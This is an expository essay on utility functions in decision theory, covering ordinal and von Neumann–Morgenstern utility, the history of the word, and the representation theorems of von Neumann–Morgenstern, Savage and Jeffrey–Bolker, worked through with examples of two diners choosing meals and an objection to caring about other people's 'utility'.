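# Utility functions as representations of preference, and what it means to care about other people's utility

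## What does it mean to say that an agent has a utility function?

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent is anything that makes choices, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a government. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers and investors, and game theorists use them to model people whose choices affect one another. More contentiously, moral philosophers use them to ask what people owe each other. The word "utility" is older than the mathematics, and one of its earlier meanings was close to happiness. This still causes confusion, especially when people talk about caring about someone else's utility.

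### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

Suppose Ann is choosing curry, pasta or soup for dinner, and she prefers curry to pasta and pasta to soup. Her *preference relation* is her ranking of all the options, with ties where she is indifferent. A *utility function* u for Ann gives one option a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it, and gives two options the same number exactly when she is indifferent between them.

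The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent Ann's ranking of curry, pasta and soup. So do 100, 2 and 1, and −1, −5 and −70, because the numbers only have to be in the same order as her ranking. Their ratios and differences therefore don't measure how much more she likes one meal than another. Curry's number is three times soup's in the first set and a hundred times soup's in the second. It is one point above pasta's in the first set and 98 points above it in the second. Economists call a utility function *ordinal* when only the order of its numbers has a meaning.

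A meal is a thin description of what is at stake in a choice. Ann may also care what she pays, whether she eats alone, and whether her friend Ben has had anything to eat. Decision theory can accommodate all of this by ranking outcomes, where an *outcome* is a complete description of everything the agent cares about in one way things could turn out, other people's lives included. Suppose Ann would rather that she and Ben both had soup than that she had curry while Ben went hungry. Then

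u_Ann(soup for Ann, soup for Ben) > u_Ann(curry for Ann, nothing for Ben).

This inequality expresses Ann's concern for Ben, but it doesn't include Ben's own preference ranking or utility numbers. Ann might want Ben to have the soup because he would enjoy it, because he needs the food, or because he would choose it himself. Her utility function ranks these two outcomes the same way whatever her reason.

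The description also has to cover more than Ann's state of mind. The economist Harsanyi points out in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want to actually have money, success, love and respect, and would not accept the illusion of having them, even one they could never detect. So "Ben has eaten" and "Ben has not eaten, but Ann believes he has" are different outcomes, and Ann can prefer the first even though her evening would feel the same either way.

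Choices often involve risk. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the term covers any risky option, not just gambling. Suppose the restaurant offers Ann a choice between pasta for certain and a surprise dish that will be curry with probability 0.8 and soup with probability 0.2. Her ranking of the three meals does not determine which option she prefers. Two people could both rank curry above pasta and pasta above soup, yet one might choose the surprise dish and the other the pasta.

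Suppose Ann is indifferent between the pasta and the surprise dish, and we assign 1 to curry and 0 to soup. The *expected value* of the surprise dish is the average of its numbers, each weighted by its probability, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. For expected values to match Ann's preferences, pasta must also get 0.8. A utility function whose expected values match an agent's preferences among lotteries is called a *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility*, or VNM utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey a few axioms has one. Most sets of numbers that put the meals in Ann's order of preference are not VNM utilities.

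| Curry | Pasta | Soup | Expected value of the surprise dish | Matches Ann's ranking of the meals? | Matches her indifference between pasta and the surprise dish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | 13 | 5 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 80.2 | Yes | No |

The set 15, 13, 5 comes from the set 1, 0.8, 0 by multiplying each number by 10 and adding 5. Multiplying by a positive number and then adding a constant is called a *positive affine transformation*. It leaves preferences among lotteries unchanged, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather unchanged. The zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, so it still makes no sense to say that curry has three times the utility of soup. But comparisons between gaps are now meaningful. In both sets that pass the test, the step from soup to pasta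 is four times the step from pasta to curry. That ratio describes the risks Ann will accept, which leaves open whether it also describes how much good the meals do her.

### How the word came to have three meanings

Broome (1991) notes in *Utility* that "utility" means usefulness in plain English. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to the property by which an object "tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", terms he treated as equivalent. His "principle of utility" was to judge actions by their tendency to produce such benefits. Broome explains that John Stuart Mill then used "Utility" as a short name for the principle itself, also called the greatest happiness principle, and its followers became known as utilitarians. For Bentham, utility was a property of things and actions, not yet a quantity of happiness inside a person.

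In 1871, William Stanley Jevons took utility to measure a person's happiness, meaning the balance of pleasure over pain in her life, and explained economic behaviour as the attempt to maximize that balance. Harsanyi calls this approach "happiness theory". He credits Jevons with one of the first clear distinctions between total utility and marginal utility, the extra utility that one more unit of a good brings. A third bowl of soup may add little to Ann's evening even if soup as a whole is worth a great deal to her. This distinction let Jevons connect utility to prices, which earlier utilitarians had been unable to do.

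Textbook histories usually then describe a contest between "cardinal" utility, in which differences between the numbers are meaningful, and ordinal utility, in which only their order is. Moscati (2011) argues in *On the Notion of Measurement in Utility Theory* that these terms are inadequate for the early period. In his account, Jevons and his contemporaries Carl Menger and Léon Walras had an older understanding of measurement, in which measuring a thing means finding its ratio to a unit, as when one measures a table in feet. This is a stricter notion than VNM utility, which gives no meaningful ratio between the utility of curry and the utility of soup. Someone who expects a utility function to give *amounts* of something is thinking of utility more as Jevons did than as modern decision theorists do.

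Economists separated utility from happiness in the first half of the twentieth century. *Measuring utility* (2019), a history of the subject, dates the emergence of both the ordinal and the cardinal notion of utility to between 1900 and 1945. Vilfredo Pareto began the change, and John Hicks did much to establish it with a book of 1939. Since then, Harsanyi writes, economists have explained behaviour by people's preferences and treated the utility function as a convenient mathematical representation of them. They could restate the whole of modern economics in terms of preferences without mentioning utility, though this would be less convenient. He gives two reasons why the change appealed to them. It freed them from an outdated psychology in which people pursue only pleasure. It also replaced happiness, which an observer can learn about only through a person's introspection, with preferences,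 which show in what people publicly choose. Harsanyi doubts, however, that choices always reveal what people really prefer.

*Lessons from economics* defines utility in terms of preference, so that one thing has greater utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. A person's preferences therefore maximise her utility by definition, whatever they are. If Ann prefers the outcome in which she gives Ben her dinner, that outcome has greater utility for her, even if she goes to bed hungry and cross. The paper says that this definition is used throughout consumer theory, general equilibrium theory and game theory, and stresses that none of these fields needs to assume that utility is the person's good. Mistakes arise because economists also use "utility" in another sense.

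The VNM sense dates from 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern published their book on game theory. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed judging risky options by expected utility in 1738, to explain why people will not stake a fortune on a gamble just because its average prize is large. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added a version based on preferences, and the theory began to regain support, according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage extended it to choices in which nobody supplies the probabilities. Savage, Milton Friedman and Jacob Marschak were among the theory's early supporters, while Paul Samuelson of MIT was at first a severe critic, as Moscati (2016) recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*. The theory nonetheless dominated the economics of individual choice under risk from the early 1950s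 until 1990.

We can find Ann's VNM utilities from her preferences among lotteries, without asking how she feels. They are easy to mistake for amounts of happiness, which is what Jevons meant by utility, because the differences between them are meaningful, as they would be in a measure of pleasure.

The move from happiness to preference also allowed theories of choice to accommodate altruism. Harsanyi objects that happiness theory leaves no room for truly altruistic acts, since it holds that people do everything for the sake of their own happiness. It implies that parents who make great sacrifices for their children are indirectly pursuing their own pleasure, which Harsanyi finds absurd. The parents may well be glad to help, but their main aim is their children's happiness. In a theory of preferences, the parents rank outcomes in which their children flourish above the others, and a utility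 function can represent that ranking as readily as a selfish one.

### An objection to valuing other people's utility

If Ann's utility function can reflect her concern for Ben, is *his* utility function what she cares about? A commenter on the online forum LessWrong answered no, under a post called *The Mere Cable Channel Addition Paradox*. The post, online by August 2012, was about population ethics, which compares possible populations by their size and by how good their members' lives are. It shows how loosely people use the word "utility". In its dialogue, a customer refuses a pair of television packages because they would bring her 110 "utilons" for $100, when her usual purchases would bring her 150. Here utility is whatever guides her spending. She then compares whole populations by their "level of utility per person", where utility means how good people's lives are.

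The commenter would not describe caring about other people as maximising their utility. The commenter calls a utility function "an abstract mathematical thing" and says one can prove that rational agents behave as if they were trying to maximise some such function. The phrase "my utility function" is useful to the commenter, who tries to be a rational agent and so to hold ideas that are consistent with a utility function, but this use does not extend to other people. The commenter writes, "When I consider other people I don't value their utility functions", and gives three reasons.

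One argument is that other people are not rational and so do not have utility functions. The proof the commenter has in mind applies only to preferences that obey certain axioms. Suppose Ben prefers curry to pasta, pasta to soup, and soup to curry. A utility function for him would have to assign curry a higher number than pasta, pasta a higher number than soup, and soup a higher number than curry, which is impossible. On this argument, if Ann tried to promote Ben's utility, she would be trying to promote something that does not exist.

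The commenter's next reason is that people who valued each other's utility would run into "difficult self-reference". If Ann's utility depends partly on Ben's, and Ben's partly on Ann's, then we need Ben's utility for a shared dinner to calculate Ann's, and Ann's to calculate Ben's. This calculation may never end, and the two numbers may not even exist.

The commenter's main reason is that, on introspection, they find they care about people's happiness, freedom and fulfilment, but not about their utility. Caring about someone's happiness can conflict with caring about their utility. Suppose Ben would rather spend the weekend on a cold, miserable climb than sit contentedly at home. Ann will hope he stays home if she cares only about his happiness, but she will hope he goes if she cares about his utility, in the sense of what he prefers.

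The commenter ends by claiming that other people do have utility in one sense, because each of them contributes to the commenter's own. But no part of that total is "an individual's utility", because the total is a combined function of everybody's happiness, freedom and fulfilment. This is partly a mathematical point. If Ann added up a number for Ben's life and a number for each other life, she could say how much of the total was due to Ben. If she also cares about equality, the value to her of making Ben happier depends on how happy everyone else is, so the total no longer divides into one share per person.

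Another participant replied that they had been using "utility" to mean "the sum total of everything a person values", and granted that the commenter's usage was probably more precise. The disagreement is therefore merely verbal unless the three reasons hold once the word has a fixed meaning, and the questions that follow test whether they do. The claim that people lack utility functions depends on what the axioms require and how much still holds when someone violates them. Algebra can largely settle whether mutual caring is viciously circular. The appeal to introspection raises the questions of how a person's utility relates to how well her life goes and what exactly she values when she cares about someone else.

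## What do the representation theorems prove?

The LessWrong commenter relied on a proof that rational agents behave as if they were maximising a utility function. Decision theorists have proved several results of this kind, called *representation theorems*. According to each theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then a numerical function of a certain form reproduces those preferences. The main theorems differ in what the agent ranks, which may be outcomes, lotteries, acts whose results depend on unknown facts, or propositions.

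### Rankings without risk

The simplest theorem is that Ann's ranking of a finite menu has a utility function if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that for any two dishes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if she likes curry at least as much as pasta, and pasta at least as much as soup, she likes curry at least as much as soup.

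The proof gives each dish a score equal to the number of dishes on the menu, including itself, that Ann likes no better than it. Curry scores 3, pasta 2 and soup 1. If Ann prefers one dish to another, transitivity ensures that every dish counted in the second dish's score is also counted in the first's. The first dish's score is higher because it also counts the first dish itself, which the second's does not.

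Counting no longer works when there are infinitely many options, for example when Ann can choose any quantities of rice for herself and Ben. In the 1950s, the economist Gérard Debreu proved, roughly, that even then, complete, transitive and *continuous* preferences over a suitable space of options have a utility function. Continuity means that if Ann prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after a small enough change to either. The suitable spaces include the usual one in economics, where an option is a list of quantities of goods.

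Continuity rules out some rankings that are complete and transitive. Suppose Ann always prefers the option that gives Ben more rice, however slight the difference, and considers her own share only to break ties. No utility function can represent her ranking, because each quantity for Ben would need its own interval of numbers, to make room for the different quantities Ann might get, and no two intervals could overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible quantities for Ben. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are fewer. An egoist who considered Ben's share only to break ties would have no utility function either, since both of them refuse to give up any of one person's rice for any amount of the other's.

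### Four axioms for choices under risk

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries. To see how it handles concern for other people, we can write each outcome as a pair, with Ann's meal first and Ben's second. Ann ranks five outcomes from best to worst: (curry, curry), (soup, soup), (curry, soup), (curry, nothing), (soup, nothing). She puts (soup, soup) above (curry, soup) because she likes eating the same dish as Ben. Two of the theorem's four axioms are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as outcomes.

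Completeness means that Ann can compare any two lotteries. If her options are soup for both, or a coin toss between (curry, curry) and (soup, nothing), she must prefer one or find them equally good. She can't answer that they are too different to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how demanding this is with a harder choice, between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Completeness holds automatically if a preference is a disposition to choose, because Ann has to choose something, but if a preference is a judgement that one option is better, she may not have made one. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and require only that she could fill in her missing preferences without breaking the other axioms.

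The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Ben, in the earlier example, prefers curry to pasta, pasta to soup, and soup to curry. Suppose he has a voucher for soup and will pay a dollar to swap a voucher for one he prefers. He pays to swap soup for pasta, then pasta for curry, then curry for soup. He now has the voucher he started with and three dollars less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

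*Continuity* in this theorem is about probabilities. If one option is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then some lottery between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. For Ann, some lottery between (curry, curry) and (soup, nothing) must be exactly as good as (soup, soup) for certain. She would break the axiom if she refused any risk of Ben going hungry, however small, to get them both a better dinner.

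Some people find continuity unreasonable when the worst outcome is terrible. Many say that no chance of winning $10 could justify a risk of death. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny risk of being killed by a car. This reply shows that people accept some risk of death for small gains, but not that it would be irrational to refuse any risk of a few outcomes, whatever the gain.

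The last axiom, *independence*, does most of the work. Take any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability k greater than zero. Then

L is at least as good as M if and only if (L with probability k, otherwise N) is at least as good as (M with probability k, otherwise N).

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* explain this with a coin that need not be fair. Suppose Ann has to order before she knows how the coin lands. If it lands heads, she and Ben get what she ordered. If it lands tails, the kitchen has only one bowl of soup left, and the outcome is (soup, nothing) whatever she ordered. Ann prefers (soup, soup) to (curry, nothing), so independence requires her to order two soups rather than one curry, because her order makes a difference only if the coin lands heads, and in that case she prefers the soups.

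Independence is much less plausible for things that happen together. Whether Ann wants butter may well depend on whether she has bread. But heads and tails can't both happen, so she will never eat what she gets on heads with what she gets on tails. Independence doesn't require her to value her own meal separately from Ben's, because the two meals are parts of a single outcome and she may care how they go together.

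The theorem also assumes that Ann cares only about the overall probabilities of the outcomes. She treats a half chance of a lottery that gives a half chance of curry the same as a one-quarter chance of curry. If she enjoyed the suspense of a second draw, the outcomes would have to include that suspense.

### Building Ann's utility function

The proof of the theorem is also a recipe for finding the numbers. Suppose an economist interviews Ann, whose preferences obey the axioms.

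The economist begins with the best and worst outcomes, (curry, curry) and (soup, nothing), and assigns them 1 and 0.

Next the economist offers Ann a choice between (soup, soup) for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. When the gamble has a 0.95 chance of (curry, curry), Ann takes it. When the chance is 0.3, she takes the soups. The economist adjusts the chance until Ann is indifferent, which happens at 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists, and independence guarantees that there is only one, because it implies that a higher chance of the better outcome always makes a gamble better.

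The economist then uses that probability as the utility:

u_Ann(soup, soup) = 0.7.

Repeating the question for the remaining outcomes gives the numbers below. For comparison, the last column has utilities for a diner who also obeys the axioms but cares only about her own dish.

| Outcome (first diner's meal, Ben's meal) | Ann's utility | Selfish diner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| (curry, curry) | 1 | 1 |
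| (soup, soup) | 0.7 | 0 |
| (curry, soup) | 0.6 | 1 |
| (curry, nothing) | 0.2 | 1 |
| (soup, nothing) | 0 | 0 |

These numbers put the outcomes in Ann's order of preference. She finds (soup, soup) exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of the best outcome, and (curry, nothing) exactly as good as a 0.2 chance of it. She prefers a 0.7 chance to a 0.2 chance, so by transitivity she prefers (soup, soup) to (curry, nothing).

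The theorem also promises that the *expected values* of these numbers match her preferences among lotteries. The economist never asked about most lotteries, so this needs an argument. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give one that consists of swapping equally good things and then simplifying the probabilities. Take a fair coin toss between (soup, soup) and (curry, nothing). Independence allows the economist to replace each of these with the gamble that Ann finds exactly as good. Heads now leads to a 0.7 chance of (curry, curry), tails leads to a 0.2 chance of it, and everything else leads to (soup, nothing). The overall chance of (curry, curry) is

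0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

So Ann finds the coin toss exactly as good as a 0.45 chance of the best outcome, and its utility is 0.45. This is also the expected value of the utilities of its two outcomes. The same reasoning works for any lottery. If outcome x has probability k and outcome y has the remaining probability, then

utility of the lottery = k × u(x) + (1 − k) × u(y).

The economist can now predict choices that Ann has never described. For example, Ann will prefer the coin toss, which has an expected utility of 0.45, to a gamble that gives (curry, curry) with probability 0.4 and (soup, nothing) otherwise.

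Without independence, the economist couldn't make the replacement. Suppose Ann placed a special value on certainty. Two soups for certain might be as good to her as a 0.7 chance of two curries, while a half chance of two soups was worse than a half chance of that gamble. The number 0.7 would then describe how she values the soups only when she is certain to get them.

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes make the same point geometrically. A lottery among just three outcomes, (curry, curry), (soup, soup) and (soup, nothing), can be drawn as a point on a graph, with the chance of (soup, soup) on the horizontal axis and the chance of (curry, curry) on the vertical axis. Independence implies that lotteries Ann finds equally good lie on a straight line, and that all such lines are parallel. If the chance of (soup, soup) goes up by 10 percentage points, the chance of (curry, curry) must go down by 7 to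 leave her indifferent, and the chance of (soup, nothing) goes down by the other 3. This rate is the same wherever she starts, which is why a single number for (soup, soup) is enough.

Conversely, anyone whose preferences match the expected values of some utility function obeys all four axioms. Obeying the axioms and having a VNM utility function are therefore equivalent, at least for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes.

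Computers have checked the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) formalises it in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) does the same in Lean 4, another such program, for both the existence and the uniqueness of the utility function. These checks confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that people obey the axioms or should obey them.

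### Where Ben comes in

Ann's utilities reflect a good deal of concern for Ben. She eats curry in both (curry, curry) and (curry, nothing), but the first has utility 1 and the second 0.2, so the gap of 0.8 is due entirely to Ben's dinner. When Ben has nothing, having curry rather than soup herself adds only 0.2. Ann is indifferent between (curry, nothing) for certain and a gamble with a one-in-five chance that they both get curry and a four-in-five chance that she gets soup and Ben gets nothing.

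The selfish diner is indifferent to all of this, but her preferences obey the same four axioms, so she has a VNM utility function too. Neither the axioms nor the proof depends on whose dinner makes an outcome better.

The economist found all of Ann's numbers by questioning only Ann, without asking Ben which meal he preferred or what risks he would take. Ben has the circular preferences that made him lose three dollars, so he has no utility function. Ann still has one, because only her own ranking of the outcomes has to obey the axioms.

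The commenter's first reason for not valuing other people's utility functions was that other people are too irrational to have them. Even if that is true, a rational agent can still care about those people and have a utility function that reflects her care. Ben's irrationality would be a problem only if Ann cared about his utility function as such. If she cares about something else in his life, her outcomes can include it, and the same construction still gives her a utility function.

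Ann's numbers also support the commenter's claim that one person's total need not be a sum of separate amounts for each individual. Suppose her utility were the sum of a number for her own meal and a number for Ben's. She prefers (soup, soup) to (curry, soup), so her number for soup would have to be higher than her number for curry. But she also prefers (curry, nothing) to (soup, nothing), which would require the reverse. Her preferences are still sensible, because she likes to eat what Ben is eating and prefers curry when he is eating nothing.

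Bringing Ben's utilities into Ann's requires another premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add one when they explain an argument of Harsanyi's about the moral value of giving fruit to two people, also called Ann and Bob. They assume that both people's evaluations and moral evaluation obey the axioms. They then add the principle that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and that it is morally better if it is also better for someone. From these premises they derive that moral value is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem includes neither this principle nor the weighted sum.

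### How much the numbers mean

The economist's choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. Suppose a colleague uses another scale, v, whose expected values also match Ann's preferences. Ann finds an outcome x exactly as good as a u(x) chance of the best outcome with the worst otherwise. So v must give x the expected value of that gamble:

v(x) = u(x) × v(best) + (1 − u(x)) × v(worst).

Rearranged, this is

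v(x) = [v(best) − v(worst)] × u(x) + v(worst).

The colleague's scale is therefore a positive affine transformation of u. If the colleague gives the worst outcome 1 and the best outcome 5, then v = 4u + 1, and (soup, soup) gets 3.8, which is still seven-tenths of the way from the bottom to the top. This is the sense in which VNM utility is *unique up to positive affine transformation*. Any other change, such as taking square roots, may keep the outcomes in order but will not correctly represent which risks Ann accepts.

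The same method extends the scale past its endpoints. Suppose a waiter offers Ann and Ben curry followed by pudding, and Ann is indifferent between (curry, curry) for certain and a 0.8 chance of the pudding dinner with (soup, nothing) otherwise. On the original scale, where (curry, curry) is 1 and (soup, nothing) is 0, the pudding dinner must have utility 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 1. An outcome worse than (soup, nothing) would get a negative number, which would mean only that it is worse than the outcome the economist chose to label 0.

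### Savage's theorem and unknown probabilities

Unlike in the examples so far, Ann makes most of her decisions without being told the odds. For example, she might have to decide whether to bring Ben soup without knowing whether he has already eaten. Savage's 1954 theorem covers such cases by deriving both an agent's utilities and her probabilities from her preferences.

Savage distinguished outcomes from states and acts. A *state* is a way the world might be that is outside Ann's control, such as Ben's having eaten. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state. Bringing soup, for example, leads to a wasted bowl of soup if Ben has eaten and to a meal for a hungry friend if he has not. If Ann's preferences among acts obey Savage's axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities for the states, and a utility function for outcomes that is unique up to positive affine transformation, such that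 she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

expected utility of an act = the sum, over all states, of (probability of the state) × (utility of the act's outcome in that state).

Preferences between bets can pin down beliefs. Suppose Ann can choose between a bet that pays $20 if Ben has eaten and one that pays $20 if he has not. If she prefers the first, she presumably thinks it more probable that he has eaten. Savage went further and used such preferences to *define* what it means for her to consider one event more probable than another.

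Comparisons with coin tosses then turn this ordering into numerical probabilities. Suppose Ann would rather bet that Ben has eaten than bet on at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, but would rather bet on at least one head in three tosses than bet that he has eaten. Her probability that he has eaten is then between 3/4 and 7/8, and comparisons with longer runs of tosses can narrow the range as far as anyone likes.

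Savage used six axioms. Ann's preferences among acts must be complete and transitive. When comparing two acts, she must ignore any states in which both have the same outcome. This is the *sure-thing principle*, which plays the role that independence plays for lotteries. Her ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state occurs, and the event she prefers to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. She must not be indifferent among all acts. Finally, the states must be divisible into events as improbable as one likes, which the coin tosses ensure. Once Savage had derived probabilities from these axioms, he could treat acts as lotteries and use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to derive utilities. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed a similar result in 1926 but did not give a full proof.

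The requirement that outcomes be equally good in every state can fail when Ann cares about Ben. Suppose the prize in her bet is a bowl of soup for Ben instead of $20. She might bet that he hasn't eaten, even if she thinks that unlikely, because the soup would do him more good if he were hungry. Someone who inferred her probabilities from this bet would get them wrong. The remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully, as "a hungry Ben gets soup" and "a full Ben gets soup".

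Savage's theorem doesn't need ready-made probabilities, but it does require Ann to have preferences about every assignment of outcomes to states, including many that could never happen. One of these assigns "a hungry Ben gets soup" to the state in which Ben has just eaten. It is hard to see how Ann could have a sensible preference about such an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension within the theory, because describing outcomes in enough detail to make some of the axioms plausible also produces nonsensical acts.

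### Jeffrey, Bolker and preferences over propositions

Savage's theory also requires, awkwardly, that Ann's acts not affect how probable the states are. Suppose she is cooking at home and Ben is more likely to come if she makes curry. Then she can't treat "Ben comes" as a state and has to use more elaborate states, such as "Ben would come for curry but not for soup".

Jeffrey proposed in 1965 that agents rank *propositions*, such as "Ann makes curry" or "Ben comes to dinner". Acts, states and outcomes all become propositions, and each has both a probability and a *desirability*, Jeffrey's term for utility. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true. If A can be true in the ways A₁, A₂ and so on, then

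Des(A) = P(A₁ given A) × Des(A₁) + P(A₂ given A) × Des(A₂) + …

Suppose Ben comes with probability 0.9 if Ann makes curry and 0.5 if she makes soup, and he eats nothing if he stays at home. With Ann's earlier utilities, the desirability of making curry is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and that of making soup is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. Ann can describe her decision as she sees it, including her influence on Ben, and she needn't have preferences about impossible acts.

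The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. It again assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that propositions can be divided into ever finer ones. Two axioms replace independence. The first, *averaging*, requires that when two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" is never more desirable than both or less desirable than both. If Ann would rather hear that Ben is having curry than that he is having soup, she ranks the news that he is having one or the other between the two.

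The other axiom, *impartiality*, concerns a test for whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose Ann finds two incompatible propositions equally desirable, and we join each of them with "or" to a third proposition that she likes better and that is incompatible with both. The less probable the original proposition, the more she values the combination, because the third proposition is then more likely to be the one that makes it true. So if she finds the two combinations equally desirable, she must think the two original propositions equally probable. Impartiality requires her to remain indifferent whichever third proposition is used for the test. Jeffrey wrote that the axiom "is there because we need it."

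Bolker's theorem has a weaker conclusion than Savage's, because the same preferences can fit several quite different sets of beliefs and desires. Suppose Ben either comes tonight or stays away, and we compare two descriptions of Ann.

| | Probability that Ben comes | Desirability of his coming | Probability that he stays away | Desirability of his staying away | Average desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
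| One description | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Another description | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 | −2 | 0 |

We get the lower row from the upper one by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 plus half its desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same number. The same rule applies to every other proposition. Each product of probability and desirability stays the same, so the averages still hold. As long as every desirability is above −2, the ranking of propositions by desirability also stays the same. The two descriptions therefore fit exactly the same preferences. But in the upper row Ann thinks Ben is as likely to come as not, while in the lower row she thinks he is three times as likely to come as not, and would mind his absence much more than she would enjoy his company.

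The ratios between gaps in desirability also change, which never happens with VNM utilities. In the upper row, good news about Ben is as far above the average as bad news is below it. In the lower row, bad news is three times as far from the average as good news. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that the two probability functions must even disagree about which of some two propositions is more probable, because on so rich a set of propositions, two functions that put everything in the same order would be the same function.

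Uniqueness returns if Ann's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Otherwise, the philosopher James Joyce suggests adding axioms about which propositions she considers more probable. He thinks the weaker conclusion is the right one, because reasonable conditions on preference should not be expected to determine a person's beliefs completely. The philosopher Richard Bradley recovers uniqueness by letting her rank conditional propositions too, such as "if Ann makes curry, Ben comes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lack of uniqueness is one of the main reasons why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Economists tend to distrust claims about beliefs and desires that preferences cannot settle.

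### What the theorems leave open

Philosophers often use these theorems to argue that rational people maximise expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls this the theorems' main import, since they derive the principle from modest and plausible constraints on preference. Obeying the axioms is equivalent only to following the instruction Buchak gives in *Decision Theory*, "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". Buchak distinguishes this instruction from advice to find one's utility function and then pursue it, which is an easy misreading of the principle. Ann can follow the instruction without ever thinking about utility, and whether her numbers also measure something in her mind is a separate question.

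The axioms place almost no restrictions on what she prefers. If she prefers (soup, soup) to (curry, nothing), they require her to keep that preference when a coin toss might make her order irrelevant, but they don't require her to have it in the first place. She could reverse all her preferences, so that she most liked to see both of them badly fed, and still obey all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Her new utility function would be the old one multiplied by −1.

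The theorems don't recommend selfishness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people commonly believe they do because many economic models happen to describe selfish people. Outcomes can include moral considerations as well as meals. If Ann objects to getting Ben's dinner by lying to the waiter, the outcome can include both the lie and the fact that she was the one who told it. An absolute prohibition is harder to accommodate. If she would not accept even the smallest chance of a particular wrong, however large the benefit, her preferences violate continuity, just as they would if she refused to risk Ben's dinner at any odds.

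The theorems also don't provide a way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Suppose Ben's preferences now obey the axioms, so that he has VNM utilities too. The last portion of curry would raise Ann's utility by 0.3 if she had it, or Ben's by 0.2 if he had it. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 10 would describe his preferences equally well and make his gain 2, so these numbers don't show that the curry would do more good for Ann.

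Running both scales from 0 to 1 doesn't make Ann's and Ben's utilities comparable. They might rank every outcome and every lottery identically, and so have the same numbers on those scales, even though the best dinner would delight Ann and be merely the least bad option for Ben. To find out which of them would gain more from the last of the curry, an economist would need information beyond their preferences among lotteries.

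## Does the utility function cause choices or only describe them?

The economist who interviewed Ann gave soup for both her and Ben a utility of 0.7, and curry for her with nothing for Ben a utility of 0.2. The economist found these numbers by asking which gambles Ann would accept, so they summarise preferences she already had. The soups' higher utility doesn't cause her to prefer them, just as finishing top of a league table doesn't cause a team to win its matches.

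R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against this mistake in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, and the economist Ken Binmore calls it the *causal utility fallacy*. The soups get the higher number because Ann prefers them, not the other way around.

Lotteries make it easy to mistake a utility function for a cause of choices. *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2006) describes how students learn to calculate a gamble's utility from the utilities of its outcomes, and then take the calculation to explain why someone likes the gamble. A coin toss between Ann's two dinners has an expected utility of 0.45, so a student may conclude that she values it as she does because of a similar calculation in her head. But preferences among lotteries come first in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, as HET Website's *The Early Debates* stresses. The calculation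 can predict Ann's next choice, but only by extending a pattern in her other choices.

Harsanyi holds that preferences explain behaviour, but this leaves open what a preference is. If it is a state of mind, it can cause Ann to order the soups, but if it is only her tendency to order them, it explains little more than the utility number did. Utility could also be a cause if the word meant the strength of a desire. Ann's desires might have had strengths before anyone asked her about gambles, and she could well choose the soups because her desire for them is stronger.

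### Behaviourists and mentalists

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views of preferences, utilities and beliefs in economic theory. According to *behaviourism*, these terms only redescribe what people do. According to *mentalism*, they refer to states of mind that are as real as the electrons in physics, though nobody can observe either directly.

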